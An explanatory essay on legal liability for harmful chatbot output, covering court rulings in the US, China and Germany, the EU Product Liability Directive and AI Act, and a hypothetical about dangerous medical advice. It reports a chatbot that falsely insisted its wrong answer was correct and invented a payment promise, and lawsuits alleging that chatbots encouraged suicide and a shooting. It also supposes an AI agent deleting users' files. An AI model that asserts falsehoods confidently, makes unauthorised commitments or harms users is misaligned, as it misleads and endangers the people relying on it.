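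So OpenAI won because it had evidence of care. A developer with an equally new product but no such evidence could not count on the same result. Goldman sees a problem with judging care by industry practice, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the practice, while smaller ones may struggle to match it. He also thinks the case was too weak for others to learn much from it.

The warnings mattered a lot because the only reader was an experienced user who already had doubts. In a defamation case, warning the reader can also protect the person described, since the harm depends on what the reader believes. The order doesn't decide what would happen if a reader believed a false answer and acted on it, as Moffatt did.

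### A service or a product?

A court in China has gone further than Cason in protecting developers. In early 2025 a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about a university campus. The chatbot gave wrong information, kept stating that the information was correct, generated a promise to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan and lost in December 2025. Lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons describe the case in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026).

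The court held that the promise did not bind the company, partly because Liang could not reasonably rely on output that is uncertain by nature. It classed the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to prove fault. One reason for that classification was that such systems lack "standardized, stable, and inspectable quality metrics".

This makes the difficulty of testing chatbots a reason for judging them more leniently. That reasoning is questionable, since a company can sample replies and measure how often a particular kind of failure occurs. The court still requires developers to display clear warnings and use industry-standard technical measures, and they have stricter duties in fields such as healthcare and psychological counselling. It also said the duty of care adjusts as the technology develops, so a lapse that is excusable now may count as careless in a few years.

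Whether a chatbot is a product is still disputed in the United States. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerns a 14-year-old who died by suicide after using a chatbot. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims in the case to proceed, without deciding whether the chatbot was defective. The classification matters because American product law is well developed and, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), "highly punitive" in the view of some.

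Even if a chatbot counts as a product, a design defect may be hard to prove. Claimants often have to identify a safer design that the maker could have used, but according to the National Law Review, nobody can trace a language model's reply to a particular piece of programming. A claimant might do better to point to a missing safeguard around the model, such as a filter or a referral to a human.

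### Rulings and lawsuits of 2026

In LG München I (2026), decided on 28 May, a regional court in Munich considered AI Overviews, the summaries Google generates for some searches. Two related publishers complained that searches for their business with the German word for "scam" produced summaries linking them to subscription traps and dubious invoices. They said Google's AI had mixed them up with unrelated companies. Google replied that it only displayed other people's information and was liable only if someone had notified it of an obvious violation. The court held that the summaries were Google's own content. It ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach.

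Google had also argued that there was no danger of repetition because machine learning had since changed the text, but the court made the order anyway. When output varies, a bad answer's disappearance is weak evidence that it won't return. The publishers reported similar summaries on three dates over three weeks.

The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that the court also rejected the argument that users should check the summaries themselves. The order is provisional, and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reports that Google planned to appeal. German courts can order someone to stop a violation without finding them careless, so the ruling does not show that Google would owe damages.

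Several American lawsuits concern much more serious harm. In a procedural ruling on 13 April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause *Lyons v. OpenAI*, a suit over a user's suicide, while a related case went through the state courts. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) notes that both cases include negligence and strict liability claims. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately in October. Their accusations have not yet been proved.

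One of OpenAI's defences resembles the moral argument that nobody could have foreseen a particular answer. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* covers a suit alleging that ChatGPT encouraged a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the attacker planned. The claimant may answer that OpenAI could foresee some users planning violence, even if it couldn't identify them.

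### The European Union's new rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, defines software as a product. It covers products that companies first place on the market after 8 December 2026, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

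The recitals in the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024, final text before signature) confirm that AI systems count as software, even when people use them over the internet. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret the rules.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's foreseeable uses and any ability it has to keep learning after release. A better version released later does not by itself prove that the earlier one was defective, so a developer can improve a new product without admitting fault.

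Warnings help a company less under these rules than they helped OpenAI in Georgia. According to the recitals, a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe, and a company can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The court must then presume that the product is defective, though the company can try to rebut this.

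But the Directive covers only some kinds of damage, and many of the harms that chatbots cause fall outside it:

| Harm | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Injury after dangerous medical advice | Yes | Personal injury |
| Medically recognised psychological harm | Yes | Counts as personal injury |
| An AI agent deletes family photographs | Yes | Loss of private data, unless the owner can restore it at no cost |
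| An AI agent deletes files used for work | No | Excludes data used for professional purposes |
| A traveller pays too much because of a wrong answer | No | Purely financial loss |
| A false accusation damages someone's reputation | No | Not among the listed kinds of damage |

Moffatt could not have used these rules to recover the fare, nor could a waiter use them to recover lost tips. Both would have to rely on other laws, such as those on negligence, contract or employment.

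Under the Directive's one defence based directly on the limits of knowledge, a company is not liable if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so it is not enough for a company to show that its own staff were unaware of the problem.

Member states can depart from this defence. A country that already holds companies liable for undiscoverable defects may keep that rule if it notifies the European Commission by 9 December 2026. A country may also introduce such a rule later, but only for specific types of product and only if the rule is proportionate and in the public interest. The same failure could therefore be excused in one member state but not in another.

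### Is an unpredicted answer an undiscoverable defect?

Suppose the shoe shop launches its chatbot in the EU in January 2027, using a model from an outside provider. Customers often ask about sore feet, and the chatbot tells people with diabetes to see a doctor about any open sore. In March the provider updates the model, and in one in 2,000 replies to such questions the chatbot now recommends softer insoles and waiting a few weeks. A customer follows this advice, the sore becomes infected, and a surgeon has to remove a toe.

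The Directive covers this kind of injury. The companies might argue that the chatbot only supplied bad information, and that information is not a product according to the recitals. The EU's Court of Justice used similar reasoning under the old rules in 2021, when it held that a harmful health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The customer could answer that the software produced the advice, whereas the recitals' examples of information are fixed content such as e-books and media files. The customer's reading seems stronger, but courts have not yet decided the point.

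Showing that the chatbot was safe in January would not help. Companies can normally avoid liability for a defect that arose after the product went on sale, but not if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control. The shop may count as a manufacturer if it presents the chatbot as its own, and the provider may be liable as the maker of a component. If the shop uses an alias, and so accepts whatever version the provider supplies, a court could find that the shop consented to the update.

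The remaining defence, based on the state of knowledge, depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, which here is the chatbot's tendency to give such advice. That tendency can be discoverable even though nobody could have predicted that this customer would receive this reply. A tester who sampled 6,000 replies to questions of this kind would have had a 95% chance of seeing such advice at least once. The European Union's recitals support this reading, since a manufacturer that designs a product able to "develop unexpected behaviour" remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

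The case is harder if the bad advice appears once in 50 million replies, because a tester would need about 150 million replies to have the same chance of seeing it. The defence might still fail, because the Directive's wording refers to whether existing knowledge allowed the defect to be discovered and doesn't mention cost. The companies could do better by arguing that such a rare failure doesn't make the chatbot defective.

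The defence is most plausible for a kind of failure that no researcher had described and no existing test could reveal. Even then it may not last, because a product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can update it, and under the recitals the state of knowledge is judged over that period. If researchers published the failure in June and the provider left the model unchanged, the provider probably could not rely on the failure having been unknown in March.

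An update can also bring an older chatbot under the new rules. It can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product in a way not foreseen in the original risk assessment and so creates or increases a risk. The law then treats the chatbot as a new product from the date of the change.

### Rules on change and consistency

Liability law deals with harm after it happens, whereas some regulations require consistent performance from the start. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants, to be appropriately accurate, and consistently so, throughout their lifetime. Because the rule concerns accuracy, a system could probably comply even if its wording varied, as long as its error rate stayed acceptable. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European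 Commission proposed delaying this to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices.

A shop's returns chatbot would not normally be high-risk. The Act itself also does not provide compensation. The Munich court noted that the Act only lets injured parties complain to a regulator, in addition to their other legal remedies. But a breach of the Act can support a claim under the Product Liability Directive, because a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred.

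In the United States, the FDA lets manufacturers of medical devices that use AI submit a plan describing the changes they expect to make, how they will test each one, and what effects the changes may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, manufacturers can make those changes without a new application. This suits a company that controls its own model, but one that depends on an outside provider can't describe in advance a server change that the provider doesn't tell it about.

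American rules also cover the software that manufacturers use to manage quality. Suzuki explains that companies must validate this software for its intended use, including when it changes, and that electronic record systems must show "consistent intended performance". If a model's answers vary from call to call, checking the effect of a change takes repeated runs. Suzuki acknowledges that regulators don't require identical output.

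### Do strict rules keep useful products away?

Cason and the Hangzhou court both worried that strict liability would make language models too risky to offer. Suppose a chatbot injures one person in every million conversations, at an average cost of €200,000 per injury, or 20 cents per conversation. If each conversation is worth €1 to the user but earns the provider only 15 cents, a provider that had to pay for every injury would lose money and might withdraw a chatbot that does more good than harm.

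The provider could charge more, since users who gain €1 should be willing to pay a few cents extra. But those who can't afford the increase would lose access, and they may have the fewest alternatives. Withdrawing strict liability would leave injured people to bear the cost of their injuries whenever the provider has been careful.

Strict liability also gives the provider a reason to adopt every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. If a filter costs 5 cents per conversation and prevents 10 cents of harm by halving the injuries, a provider that pays for injuries will want it. Under negligence, the provider has the same reason only if a court is likely to notice the missing filter. Negligence still rewards effort, however. In a commentary on *Walters*, AEI, an American think tank, argues that the outcome encourages other companies to work on reducing false statements, as OpenAI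 did.

In the Directive's recitals, European lawmakers predict that the revised strict liability rules will encourage the use of AI by giving businesses legal certainty and giving injured people the same protection whatever the technology. The Directive also limits the burden on developers by excluding free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity, and by allowing a small software company to agree with a business customer that the customer won't pass on the cost of a claim. The recitals contain no figures for the effect on innovation, and the published account of the Hangzhou ruling contains none for the opposite prediction.

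Some critics of the industry want legislators to define the required care in advance. *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for a statutory duty of care for chatbot companies rather than voluntary commitments. Such a duty could set minimum standards for testing, monitoring and withdrawing a faulty update. A company would then find it harder to meet the legal standard merely by doing what its competitors do, which is the weakness Goldman identified in *Walters*.
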